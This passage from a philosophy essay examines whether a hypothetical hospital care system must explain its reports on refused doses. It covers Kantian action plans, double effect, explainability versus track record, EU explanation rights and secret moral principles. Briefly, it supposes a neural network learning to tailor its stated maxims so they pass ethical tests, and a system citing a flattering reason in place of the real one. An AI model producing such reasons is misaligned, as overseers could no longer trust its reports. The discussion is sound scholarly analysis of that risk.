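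This plan passes because the circumstances are so rare that the driver could probably still get away with it if every ambulance driver did the same.

But suppose he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children from day care because the engine wouldn't start. Then neither the boss nor the traffic was essential to his reason. His real plan is to use the siren whenever it's important to be on time, he'll be late without it, and he can get away with it. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would start monitoring them and he couldn't get away with it, so this plan fails. The trip was the same, but stating the reason more narrowly turned a wrong act into a permissible one.

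Hooker and Kim exclude the narrow version by requiring an action plan to be maximal, meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning:

If C ⇒ A is an action plan, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan for any C′ strictly stronger than C, meaning that C′ implies C but C does not imply C′.

The plain arrow → means "implies", so C′ is a narrower set of conditions than C. In words, if the driver would use the siren whenever it was important to be on time, a description that adds conditions doesn't match his plan, even if those conditions held that day.

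Kantians call the underlying problem the tailoring objection. Singh's example is a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe. The maxim passes, although it clearly shouldn't, and Singh lists the difficulty of deciding which circumstances are relevant as a limitation of the system. Olson avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims, so consent has to go into the description of the act, as when the surgeon cuts a *willing* patient. But acts can be misdescribed too, and Olson concedes that the logic might permit Karli's murder if it were described as "destroys a collection of cells".

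To find the driver's real plan, we had to ask what he would do on a different day. A deontologist likewise needs to know what a system would do in other cases, as well as what it did in this one. If the care system's stated reason for a report is that the patient refused a heart drug, she needs to know whether it would also have reported a refused vitamin pill. If it would, the kind of drug wasn't part of the reason.

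Machines complicate this because a programmer could write the narrow plan, including the boss, into an ambulance's software. The vehicle would never use its siren for the day-care run, so the narrow rule would describe its behaviour completely and would pass the test. To find the plan that fails, a critic would have to ask why the programmer wrote the rule, and the answer may not be in the code.

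Kim and colleagues do treat the software designer as the agent in a later ambulance case. The designer has the ambulance use its siren whenever that would get it there sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might stop making way, and the siren would no longer save any time. The plan would fail even if the city had approved it, because it doesn't depend on avoiding detection or punishment.

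### Consent and other people's plans

Hooker and Kim see no clear reason to think that either option in the case of the refused dose fails the generalization test. They also apply a principle of joint autonomy, on which an agent must not adopt a plan that interferes with the plans of others. Suppose *a* has the plan C ⇒ A and *b* has the plan D ⇒ B. Then *a* violates *b*'s autonomy when

□P( C(a) ∧ D(b) ) ∧ □( A(a) ↪ ¬B(b) )

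Here □ means that *a* can't rationally deny what follows, and the hooked arrow means "prevents". So *a* has to accept that both sets of reasons could apply at once, and that *a*'s act would stop *b* from acting. The principle is "joint" because it also covers groups. John Hooker, the first author, explains why in a separate paper, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018). Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know whose plans it will wreck, but does know that it will wreck somebody's.

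The conditions in the other person's plan matter as much as the act. Suppose you intend to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. I violate your autonomy if I drag you back from an empty road, but not if I drag you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because you never planned to cross in front of one.

On this view, notifying the supervisor in the original case doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, although the Andersons assumed that it did. The patient may not want the supervisor to know, but the message doesn't prevent the patient from doing anything. Hooker and Kim therefore change the case so that a report leads to the loss of some privileges. In their notation, with words in place of letters, the rule they defend is:

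Consented(b) ∧ Refused(b) ⇒ Notify(a, b)

That is, if patient *b* has given informed consent to notification and has refused the dose, system *a* notifies the supervisor. The table compares this rule with one that ignores consent.

| Patient's plan | Notify if the patient consented and refused | Notify if the patient refused |
|---|---|---|
| Use the privileges after taking the dose | No conflict, since the patient can't have both taken and refused it | No conflict, for the same reason |
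| Use the privileges after refusing the dose, having never consented | No conflict, since the patient can't both have consented and not have consented | Conflict |

Interference requires both sets of reasons to hold at once, which is possible only in the bottom right cell. The rule with consent therefore respects autonomy, while the other rule is wrong if any patient has the second plan.

The table omits the patient who signed the form, refused the dose and still intends to use the privileges. Hooker and Kim argue that a rational plan to use the privileges after a refusal has to include not having consented, so this patient's plan is incoherent and blocking it violates nobody's autonomy. This is reasonable only if the consent was real. Hooker and Kim require that patients understand what will follow if they refuse, perhaps through a conversation instead of a stack of papers, and that they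 have realistic alternatives to agreeing. A log entry reading "consent: yes" can't establish either. A critic would need to know what the staff told the patient and what would have happened if the patient had declined to consent. The rule also contains no dates, so it doesn't settle what the system should do about a patient who signed on admission and changed their mind a month later.

Hooker also allows for implied consent. For example, a householder may tie up a burglar without violating the burglar's autonomy if it would be irrational to deny that the burglar would do the same with the roles reversed. If a care system relied on implied consent, its makers would have to disclose that they had inferred it and how, because the patient may want to dispute the inference.

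Probabilities matter less in these tests than in calculating expected value. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who can either hit a pedestrian or brake hard with another car close behind. They argue that braking doesn't violate the other driver's autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that a collision is avoidable, even if it probably isn't. Nobody could rationally believe that driving on is compatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver should brake. A consequentialist would want to know how likely and how severe a collision would be. For this test, a deontologist needs to know only when believing in a safe stop would become irrational, though that point may be hard to specify.

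The deontologist still needs some of the information on the consequentialist's list. Hooker and Kim's third principle requires the agent to be able to believe that no other permissible option would produce more utility. Checking this takes the same forecast and value function, but only for options that pass the other two tests.

### What the machine itself explains

Hooker and Kim claim that their approach lets a machine explain itself by citing the maximal action plan that generated the rule behind its action. For example, the system might tell a patient who asks about a report that it reports patients who have consented and then refuse a dose.

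However, most of this explanation comes from people. In Hooker and Kim's account, the programmer is the agent, the tests depend on what the programmer knows and can rationally believe, and humans have to identify the maximal plans. The machine can find the rule that fired, but a person wrote the plan stored with it. If the programmer's real reason was to protect the hospital against lawsuits and the stored plan mentions only consent, the machine will always give the more flattering reason instead of the real one, even when it identifies the rule correctly.

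The machine's explanation is in effect the programmer's testimony. It is still valuable, because the programmer committed to a reason before anyone complained, and critics can test that reason. If it was consent, the system shouldn't report patients who never consented. Methods that extract reasons directly from a program could also make critics less dependent on testimony.

A single rule may also have more than one plan behind it. Suppose a software company wrote the consent rule out of respect for patients, but the hospital switched it on to keep track of difficult patients. The company's plan could pass every test while the hospital's fails. Hooker and Kim describe only one programmer and don't say whose plan the machine should cite. Any right to an explanation would have to specify this, since a patient with a complaint against the hospital needs to know the hospital's plan.

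Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules, because action plans are rules. This makes it easy to find out which rule fired, but knowing the rule doesn't explain why the programmer included it.

### Does the intention matter?

The argument so far assumes that an agent's reasons help determine whether an act is permissible. Some deontologists reject this. In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) names Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson as the critics he has to answer. If they are right, a machine's makers need to disclose much less about how it decides.

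The view they oppose is that intentions can affect permissibility. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), most moral philosophers accepted it until about forty years earlier. Its traditional expression is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that we may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine permits a tactical bomber to attack a military target while foreseeing the deaths, but forbids a terror bomber to use the deaths to weaken the enemy's resolve.

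A version of this could arise on the ward. Suppose a report always distresses the patient. One hospital sends reports so that a supervisor can talk the patient into taking the medication, and the distress is a side effect. Another sends them because the humiliation will make patients stop refusing. There the distress is the means, and the reports would be useless if patients didn't mind them. The outcome-scoring system might record the distress as 4 in both hospitals, so a believer in double effect also needs to know how the report was supposed to do good.

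The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an unintended harm is permissible only if the good is in proportion to it and the agent has looked for less harmful alternatives. The makers would therefore also have to tell a deontologist, as they would a consequentialist, whether the system considered a second reminder.

Thomson objects that the doctrine has absurd implications. Wołk quotes two of her cases as Scanlon retells them. In one, a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, but the drug will also cause death. It seems strange that the doctor may give the drug if the intention is to relieve the pain directly, but not if the intention is to relieve it by causing death. In the other, an air force commander asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions plant is permissible, given that it will also kill civilians and probably reduce support for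 the war. The prime minister wouldn't answer that it depends on what the commander would intend.

Scanlon's *Intention and Permissibility* also tries to explain why the doctrine is so appealing. It distinguishes between using a principle in advance to guide an action and using it afterwards to appraise how the agent decided. As Lillehammer puts it in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, the doctrine looks plausible because people confuse the two. For Scanlon, an act is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it. Permissibility can depend on what the agent knew or should have foreseen, but the agent's intention generally affects only how much blame they deserve and what the act means to other people.

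This would make the ambulance case much simpler. Other road users could presumably reject any principle that lets ambulances use sirens without an emergency, whether the driver is late for his boss or for his children. The driver couldn't change the verdict by restating his reason, and a critic would need to know only that there was no emergency and that he knew it. For the care system, she would need to know about consent, promises and foreseeable harm, but not what the hospital was trying to achieve.

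FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by arguing that Thomson and others misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from particular instances, so that permissibility doesn't depend on the character of the individual agent. If he is right, a hospital might have to show what type of act its reporting is, but not what its managers were thinking.

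Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose argument Wołk also discusses, compares a terror bomber who only wants to minimise civilian deaths overall with a tactical bomber who doesn't care about civilians at all. The terror bomber seems to deliberate better. If we still think only the terror bombing is wrong, we can't simply be confusing whether an act is permissible with how well the agent deliberates.

Double effect has a practical weakness, because experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A hospital that approves of its own system may therefore sincerely describe the patients' distress as a side effect, while a critic calls it the purpose of the reports. In a disclosure, describing how the reports are supposed to change patients' behaviour would be more useful than either label.

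The dispute isn't settled, but it affects the demand for reasons less than it might seem. Scanlon himself accepts that permissibility sometimes depends on an agent's reasons, often because of what the act means. One example might be a hospital that presents its reports as care while using them to build a case against the patient. He also thinks reasons matter to blame. On his view, the hospital may not have to explain its aims to a patient who asks only whether this report was permissible, but its aims matter on either view when the patient is deciding whether to trust it again.

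### Can a machine have a maxim?

A more basic objection is that a machine has no maxims to disclose. Sanwoolu (2025) attributes a version of it to Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who argue that deontology, unlike consequentialism, applies only to moral agents. If AI systems aren't moral agents, they can't violate duties, just as a falling rock doesn't act wrongly when it kills someone.

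Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems lack the free will and autonomy that Kant required, but argues that deontological principles can still be useful for them. A child can tell the truth because a parent insists on it, without understanding why honesty matters. Similarly, a machine could simulate forming a maxim and testing whether everyone could act on it. The machine would be constrained by morality without being accountable to it. Sanwoolu adds that the test would explain the machine's decisions well.

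In 2024, Sanwoolu tested how far an existing system could do this by telling Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asking for Harry's maxim. Gemini suggested that Harry was willing to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that this maxim couldn't be universal. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini offered three. By its assessment, using whatever appliances are available would probably fail the test of universality, using the oven because Harry couldn't afford a better one might pass or fail, and using it just this once while working towards something more sustainable would probably pass.

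Sanwoolu takes the answers as evidence that such models can be sensitive to context, but notes that Gemini often argued from consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction. The answers also reproduce the ambulance problem. Harry baked the bread once, and Gemini found four maxims for that act, with different verdicts. "Just this once" is the kind of condition someone would add to get a maxim through the test. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the prompt contained nothing about why Harry used the oven.

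Hooker is more willing to attribute reasons to machines. In his view, a machine is an agent if we can reasonably explain its behaviour by reasons it gives. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and explains, when asked, that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If such conversations routinely make sense, we can treat the robot as acting on reasons, even if we also know its code. He thinks this requires some transparency, but far less than complete transparency, since we learn to read other people's motives without complete access to their minds.

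On this view, the robot's answers have to fit the rest of its behaviour. If it gives rust as its reason and then washes the car, we should stop believing it. Hooker suggests building such machines with a neural network, which might learn to "concoct" reasons for its decisions that would then have to pass ethical tests. This is riskier, because a network that can produce four maxims for one loaf of bread could learn to produce the one that passes.

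It would help if the machine had to form its maxim first and could act only if the maxim passed. The maxim would then have some influence on the decision, and a deontologist could ask to see the maxims that failed. She would still have to check that the machine hadn't tailored the maxim to pass, which she could do by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the machine acts differently. If she accepts none of these replies and thinks that only people have maxims, she can judge the people who built and installed the system, but she would need to know their reasons.

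## The view that a good record is enough

A hospital manager might think these demands for explanation are misguided, since nobody expects a thermometer to explain its readings. The manager could argue that if the care system has dealt with thousands of refused doses and the patients have done well, people already have the best possible reason to rely on it. The hospital should then spend its money on more testing rather than explanations. Several philosophers have defended parts of this position. Their arguments are strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, but people often disagree about that in moral decisions.

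### Results before theories

The philosopher Alex John London draws his argument from medicine, where patients expect experts to explain their recommendations and the experts often can't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain how it works. Patients had good grounds for taking both drugs because they had worked for other people.

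Explanations have sometimes made treatment worse. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because, in theory, this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Vitamins were widely expected to protect people, but researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

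London's argument has three premises. Patients most need recommendations that lead to good results when followed. Where doctors understand the causes of a disease poorly, careful tests are better evidence of good results than explanations are. And nobody can explain some of the most accurate systems. A general rule requiring explanations would therefore harm some patients, for example by leaving their diseases undiagnosed.

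The argument's premises are plausible in medicine, and its conclusion is fairly modest. London would let a system perform only the specific tasks on which it has passed tests, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and repeat the checks as conditions change. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) defends a requirement of explanation but makes room for this argument by treating the requirement as a prima facie duty, which other duties can outweigh. Accuracy may outweigh it when a wrong diagnosis would have severe consequences.

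A good record shows only that a model predicts well what it was tested on, as a well-known case about pneumonia illustrates. A neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than simpler models did, but it ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The researchers decided to use a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who would die given the usual care and wrong only about who would die without it, so the researchers should have decided which of these they wanted to predict and tested for that.

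This is a fair reply, but the researchers noticed the problem because a rule-based model trained on the same data had produced the odd rule in a form they could read. Someone who looked only at the network's accuracy would have had no reason to check whether it was predicting the wrong thing.

### Explanation as a means

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, questions whether interpretability should be a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. It might mean that a person could work through every step of the calculation, or only that someone can give a plausible explanation of the result afterwards. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as finding out whether a system discriminates, and that there may be better ways to achieve them.

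An example from Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, supports her. A system that classifies photographs of moles outperformed dermatologists at recognising malignant ones, but it does poorly on dark skin. Robbins points out that it doesn't use skin colour in its classifications. The explanation of any single classification might therefore look acceptable, but comparing error rates across skin tones would reveal the problem.

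Krishnan's conclusion holds for any purpose that people can achieve without an explanation. For example, they can detect discrimination in error rates by comparing results. It is less clear what could replace an explanation for a deontologist who wants to know whether a hospital reports patients to help them or to humiliate them, because the two hospitals described earlier could have identical results.

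### Decisions that need explaining

Robbins argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on whether it could cause harm, not on who or what makes it. He demands to know why when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be a mistake to conclude that children in general must be explicable, and he thinks people make the same mistake when they demand that AI be explicable.

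On this view, many uses of machine learning need no explanation. One system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins says that it can't cause harm, since the worst it can do is miss a case that the operator would have missed without it. He acknowledges that operators may start to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system finds one. But testing would address this problem, too, better than explanations would. A trial could compare operators with and without the system, whereas an explanation of each alert wouldn't cover the calls on which there was no alert.

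Robbins, however, doesn't think a good record is always enough. He imagines the best heart surgeon in the world leaving a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asks why, saying that the best surgeon must have decided well doesn't answer the question. For decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing someone a loan, he would rule out machine learning and allow only programs whose considerations people have written in by hand. If a care system's reports caused patients to lose some privileges, its decisions would probably require an explanation too.

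He bases this partly on an argument that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose:

1. An explanation helps a person check a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable.
2. If people know which considerations are acceptable, programmers can write them into an ordinary program.
3. So wherever explanations would help people check decisions, machine learning is unnecessary.

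The second premise is the weak point. Recognising a bad consideration is much easier than writing down all the good ones. A nurse who learns that the care system sends fewer reports on the night shift can see that the time of day shouldn't matter, even if she couldn't write a complete policy on refused doses. And a list of acceptable considerations doesn't include a way to combine them. Ten considerations, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and knowing that all ten are relevant isn't enough to determine what to do in any of them. Even with only two, relapse and distress, a small change in the weight of distress reversed the decision to notify.

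Robbins discusses systems that find considerations nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic system relied on a patient's exact eye colour, doctors could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if so, add it to an ordinary program. That works for a single factor but may not work when the system's advantage comes from how it combines hundreds of them. People might still be able to spot an unacceptable factor in such a system's explanation, so explanations can be useful for systems that nobody could have written by hand. They would let people veto some decisions, but wouldn't prove that the rest were right.

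### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and several co-authors argue that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Human decision-makers are often wrong about what influenced them, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. Even so, we ask what a judge believed and was trying to achieve, not for a scan of the judge's brain. Zerilli and his co-authors think explanations of machines should be of the same kind.

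This is a convincing objection to demanding a complete account of a network's inner workings, but it doesn't support relying on the record alone. If machines and people should be treated equally, machines should give reasons wherever people have to. Judges in many courts must give reasons for a sentence however good their past decisions have been, and a nurse with an excellent record would still have to answer a patient who asked why she had broken a confidence.

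People and machines also differ in ways that could justify different standards, and not all of these differences are reasons to require an explanation. A faulty care system repeats its mistake in every hospital that installs it, whereas a nurse's hidden prejudice affects the patients on her ward, so there is reason to demand more of the machine. But its makers can test it on 10,000 invented patients before it is used on a real one, which nobody can do with a nurse, so a tested machine may have a much better record than any person could show.

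The comparison with people also depends on the machine's explanation being true. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that explanations of deep networks are often interpretable but have no fuller account behind them that is faithful to how the network computes its predictions. People's explanations can be unfaithful too, but when we discover that a colleague's stated reason was a rationalisation, we stop accepting it as the reason. Treating machines equally would mean doing the same with their explanations.

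### What the record would count

London's argument depends on a result that researchers can measure without first settling a moral question. In a cancer trial, they can count how many patients survive. On the ward, they can count relapses, but they can't determine from that whether the system acted rightly.

On the invented ward with 1,000 refusals, notifying every time has a net benefit of 800 if distress counts as 4 and a net harm of 1,200 if it counts as 6. The record of 48 prevented relapses is the same in both cases, and data from another million patients wouldn't show whether 4 or 6 is correct. A consequentialist can rely on the record only after she has agreed with the hospital about values.

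Another option is to measure how often the system agrees with human experts. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 patients had asked for privacy, and that a panel of ethicists thinks the system should report everyone else. A system that reports all 1,000 agrees with the panel 97% of the time, even though it ignores every request for privacy. Listing those 30 patients separately would expose the fault, but somebody would first have to realise that requests for privacy matter. Robbins says that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable. Records are similarly limited, because people have to know what to count.

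A deontologist can make some use of records too. If a duty is specific enough to state in advance, such as never reporting a patient who hasn't consented, an auditor can count how often the system breaks it. This may even be easier than counting good consequences, since the auditor doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. But the count wouldn't show whether the hospital was using its reports to build a case against difficult patients, or whether patients understood the consent form they signed.

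### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test that seems to avoid the need for an agreed measure. It adapts the mathematician Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine might count as intelligent if a questioner couldn't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In the Moral Turing Test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if questioners can't pick it out more often than they would by guessing. The questioners don't have to agree on a moral theory, because they only try to tell the machine from the person.

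Allen and his co-authors saw several problems with this, including that a conversation tests how well the machine can state reasons, which might satisfy a Kantian but not a utilitarian who cares about what it does. They therefore considered a version in which judges read pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, with no clues to which is which. A machine might still give itself away by behaving better than people usually do. So that this wouldn't count against it, the judges could instead say which agent acted less morally, and the machine would pass if they didn't choose it more often than the person.

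Even this version sets a low standard, as its inventors recognised, because people often behave badly. A machine could pass if it lied about as often as the average person, or if it occasionally did something terrible but did well in the other comparisons.

Descriptions of what the agents did can also leave out why they did it. If the judges read only that each agent told a supervisor about a refused dose, they would have no grounds for choosing between them. Yet the nurse may have acted out of concern for the patient, while the system responded to a tone of voice that it associated with complaints. If Scanlon is right that reasons seldom affect permissibility, leaving them out may do little damage, as long as the descriptions mention consent and foreseeable harm. If he is wrong, the judges need the reasons too, and the organisers would have to find out what the machine's reasons were, which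 the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

If a machine's decisions match people's, that is evidence that it will act acceptably in similar cases, but it doesn't show that the machine acts for acceptable reasons or how it will behave outside the tested range.

### What the affected person is owed

So far, the question has been how the hospital or a critic could know that the care system's decisions are good. A patient might accept that its decisions are usually good and still want to know why it reported her.

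Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a group of abilities that people need in order to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. The interest is especially strong in institutions that have power over people who can't easily leave, and a hospital ward can be one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

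1. People in such institutions have a serious interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest.
3. Protecting it requires explanations of the rules behind decisions, including how the rules led to a decision and what justifies having them.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

The ward case gives some support to the second and third premises. A patient who hears that the system is right 97% of the time can't do anything with that figure. If she hears that it reported her because she had refused a dose and had a consent form on file, she can say that she never signed the form, or withdraw her consent before the next dose. If she were told why the rule exists, she could argue that the hospital should change it.

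Someone who thinks the record is enough could reply that an independent auditor would protect patients better than they could protect themselves. Most patients are ill, busy or unfamiliar with hospital policy, and an auditor could detect patterns that no patient could see, as with the moles. But the auditor doesn't know that this patient's signature was forged, or that she refused the dose because the last one made her sick. She would have to raise these things herself, and she might not know they were relevant. So auditing seems to supplement self-advocacy without replacing it.

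The premise about lost accuracy is harder to assess. Suppose the best explainable version of the care system prevented 45 relapses per 1,000 refusals, compared with 48 for an opaque version. Respecting the right to an explanation would then mean three more relapses per 1,000 refusals. Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad a relapse is, and the patients who would relapse have interests too. London's argument is strongest in cases like this, but it gives no reason to withhold explanations that don't reduce accuracy.

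Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, locate the wrong earlier. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties are partly epistemic, concerning what decision-makers know or believe, and partly practical, concerning how they act. Such a violation is a weighty objection to using an opaque system, though other considerations could presumably outweigh it.

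On this view, an explanation after the event may come too late. If the patient refused the dose because it had made her sick, the hospital should have considered that before reporting her. Even a clear explanation that the system could not record her reason would only confirm that nobody had considered it. The duty could also support keeping a nurse involved in the decision, even if the nurse explained nothing.

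A defender of this view might answer that relying on a well-tested system is one way of considering someone properly. A doctor who trusts a reliable blood test isn't neglecting the patient, even if she doesn't know the chemistry. This is a good answer when the test measures everything relevant, and when it doesn't, the doctor can see what it leaves out and ask the patient about it. With an opaque care system, the staff may not know which facts about the patient the system has used, and so may not know what to ask.

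Robbins disagrees about who should receive the explanation. He thinks its purpose is to let someone accept or overrule the decision, so it should go to the person using the system. An applicant told that a bank refused her a loan because of her debt-to-income ratio can't tell whether the ratio justified the refusal, but a loan officer can. He allows that applicants should sometimes get explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. Cheon thinks both groups need explanations, decision-makers to preserve their autonomy and the people affected so that their trust has some justification. The two groups often know different things, so each may find mistakes that the other would miss.

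### What EU law requires

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation whatever the system's record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

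The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it gave her indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. It refused to explain further, saying its method was a trade secret.

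The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It linked this to her right to contest the decision, which she couldn't fully exercise without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

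The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation makes a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, with one category excepted, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It wouldn't cover a care robot that counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device.

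The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 because of delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 86 isn't among the exceptions, so the right it grants formally applies already. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so people may not be able to use the right before then.

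Neither law treats a good record as a substitute for an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't have satisfied the Court by showing that its scores accurately predict unpaid bills. The GDPR does entitle people to learn the envisaged consequences of the processing for them, but a consequentialist would need to know far more to judge the decision. The GDPR right is mainly about rules and the grounds for applying them, and the words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that is plausible but false. Article 86 is vaguer, because the "main elements" of a decision could be the data, the rule or the reasons. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act.

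The explanation doesn't have to show that the decision was morally right. A company could tell an applicant exactly which principle it had applied, and the principle could still be unfair. The deontologist would still ask why the company adopted it, but the applicant would at least know which principle to challenge.

### What would decide between the views

Trying to agree on a measure could settle part of the disagreement. Before a hospital installs a care system, it could ask patients, staff and ethicists of different schools which results would count as failures. They might all agree that reporting someone who hasn't consented is a failure, and a record could then show how well the system avoids it. If they can't agree on how much distress preventing a relapse would justify, a good record won't resolve the matter, and the hospital will have to disclose and defend the weights it chose.

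An experiment could test whether explanations help people find wrong decisions. Researchers could build several copies of a care system, each with a hidden fault, such as ignoring refusals of consent at night or misjudging the risk for older patients. Some reviewers would get only the system's record, some only explanations of individual decisions, and some both. If reviewers with only the record found as many faults as the others, the practical case for explanations would be much weaker. The result might well depend on the fault, since error rates would probably reveal misjudged risks more easily than ignored refusals.

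Neither method would settle whether the patient is owed an explanation for its own sake. Suppose the system had a spotless record by every conceivable measure, and the hospital still refused to tell a patient why it had reported her. A consequentialist would say the refusal is wrong only if explaining would have had better results. Vredenburgh's argument implies that the refusal wrongs her by leaving her unable to speak up for herself, unless explaining would be too great a burden. Anyone who accepts that argument also has to say how great a burden is too great, for instance whether an explanation for each of 1,000 patients is worth three relapses.

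## May a machine's moral principles be kept secret?

A hospital might want to keep part of its care system's policy secret even if it explains every report to the patient concerned. Suppose the system's designers find that it does the most good if it ignores the first refusal of any patient whose risk of relapse is low. If patients knew about this exception, many more would skip a dose, and the exception would do more harm than good. A consequentialist already decides whether to explain something by looking at the effects of explaining it. They can decide whether to publish a principle in the same way, and may conclude that the hospital should keep the exception secret. Many deontologists think a principle can't be sound if it works only while people don't know about it.

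### Acts that are right only in secret

The classic defence of keeping moral principles secret is a passage in *The Methods of Ethics* by the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints from the 1907 edition. Sidgwick argues that a utilitarian might conclude that people in unusual circumstances, or with unusual qualities of intellect or character, would do more good by breaking an ordinary moral rule. A community of enlightened utilitarians could recognise this exception openly, but in actual communities, announcing it might weaken respect for the rule and do more harm than the exception does good. Sidgwick infers that an act may be right if the agent can do it in comparative secrecy, even though it would be wrong to do it openly, and that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.

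This view is known as esoteric morality. Sidgwick admitted that it was paradoxical, and thought that utilitarians should keep the view itself fairly secret.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010; published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013) defends Sidgwick and gives an example for each of his claims. In one, a soldier has deserted, for which the fixed penalty is life imprisonment, and he begs a general to spare him for the sake of his two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know about the desertion, so the general gives him duties behind the front line and has the records destroyed. The pardon would be wrong if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, because the army would then fight less well. But if nobody finds out, the children keep their father and the army loses nothing.

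Another example is a surgeon who could kill one patient during a delicate operation and use the organs to save four others, without anyone suspecting. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the killing would be right if the secrecy were perfect. They wouldn't recommend it even in private, because real surgeons can't be certain of secrecy or of their own self-control, and patients who heard of such a case would be afraid to go to hospital.

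They also think that consequentialists should usually favour openness. People who act openly can learn from criticism, whereas a closed group tends to persuade itself that whatever suits it is best for everyone. Societies work better when people share a moral code and trust each other to follow it. And if what matters is satisfying people's preferences, deceiving people who don't want to be deceived is bad for them even if they never find out.

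These reasons apply with some force to machines. The general had to hide one decision, but a care system applies its secret exception in every hospital that installs the system, and each refusal it ignores is a clue to the rule. A manufacturer that keeps its policy secret can also easily confuse its patients' interests with its own.

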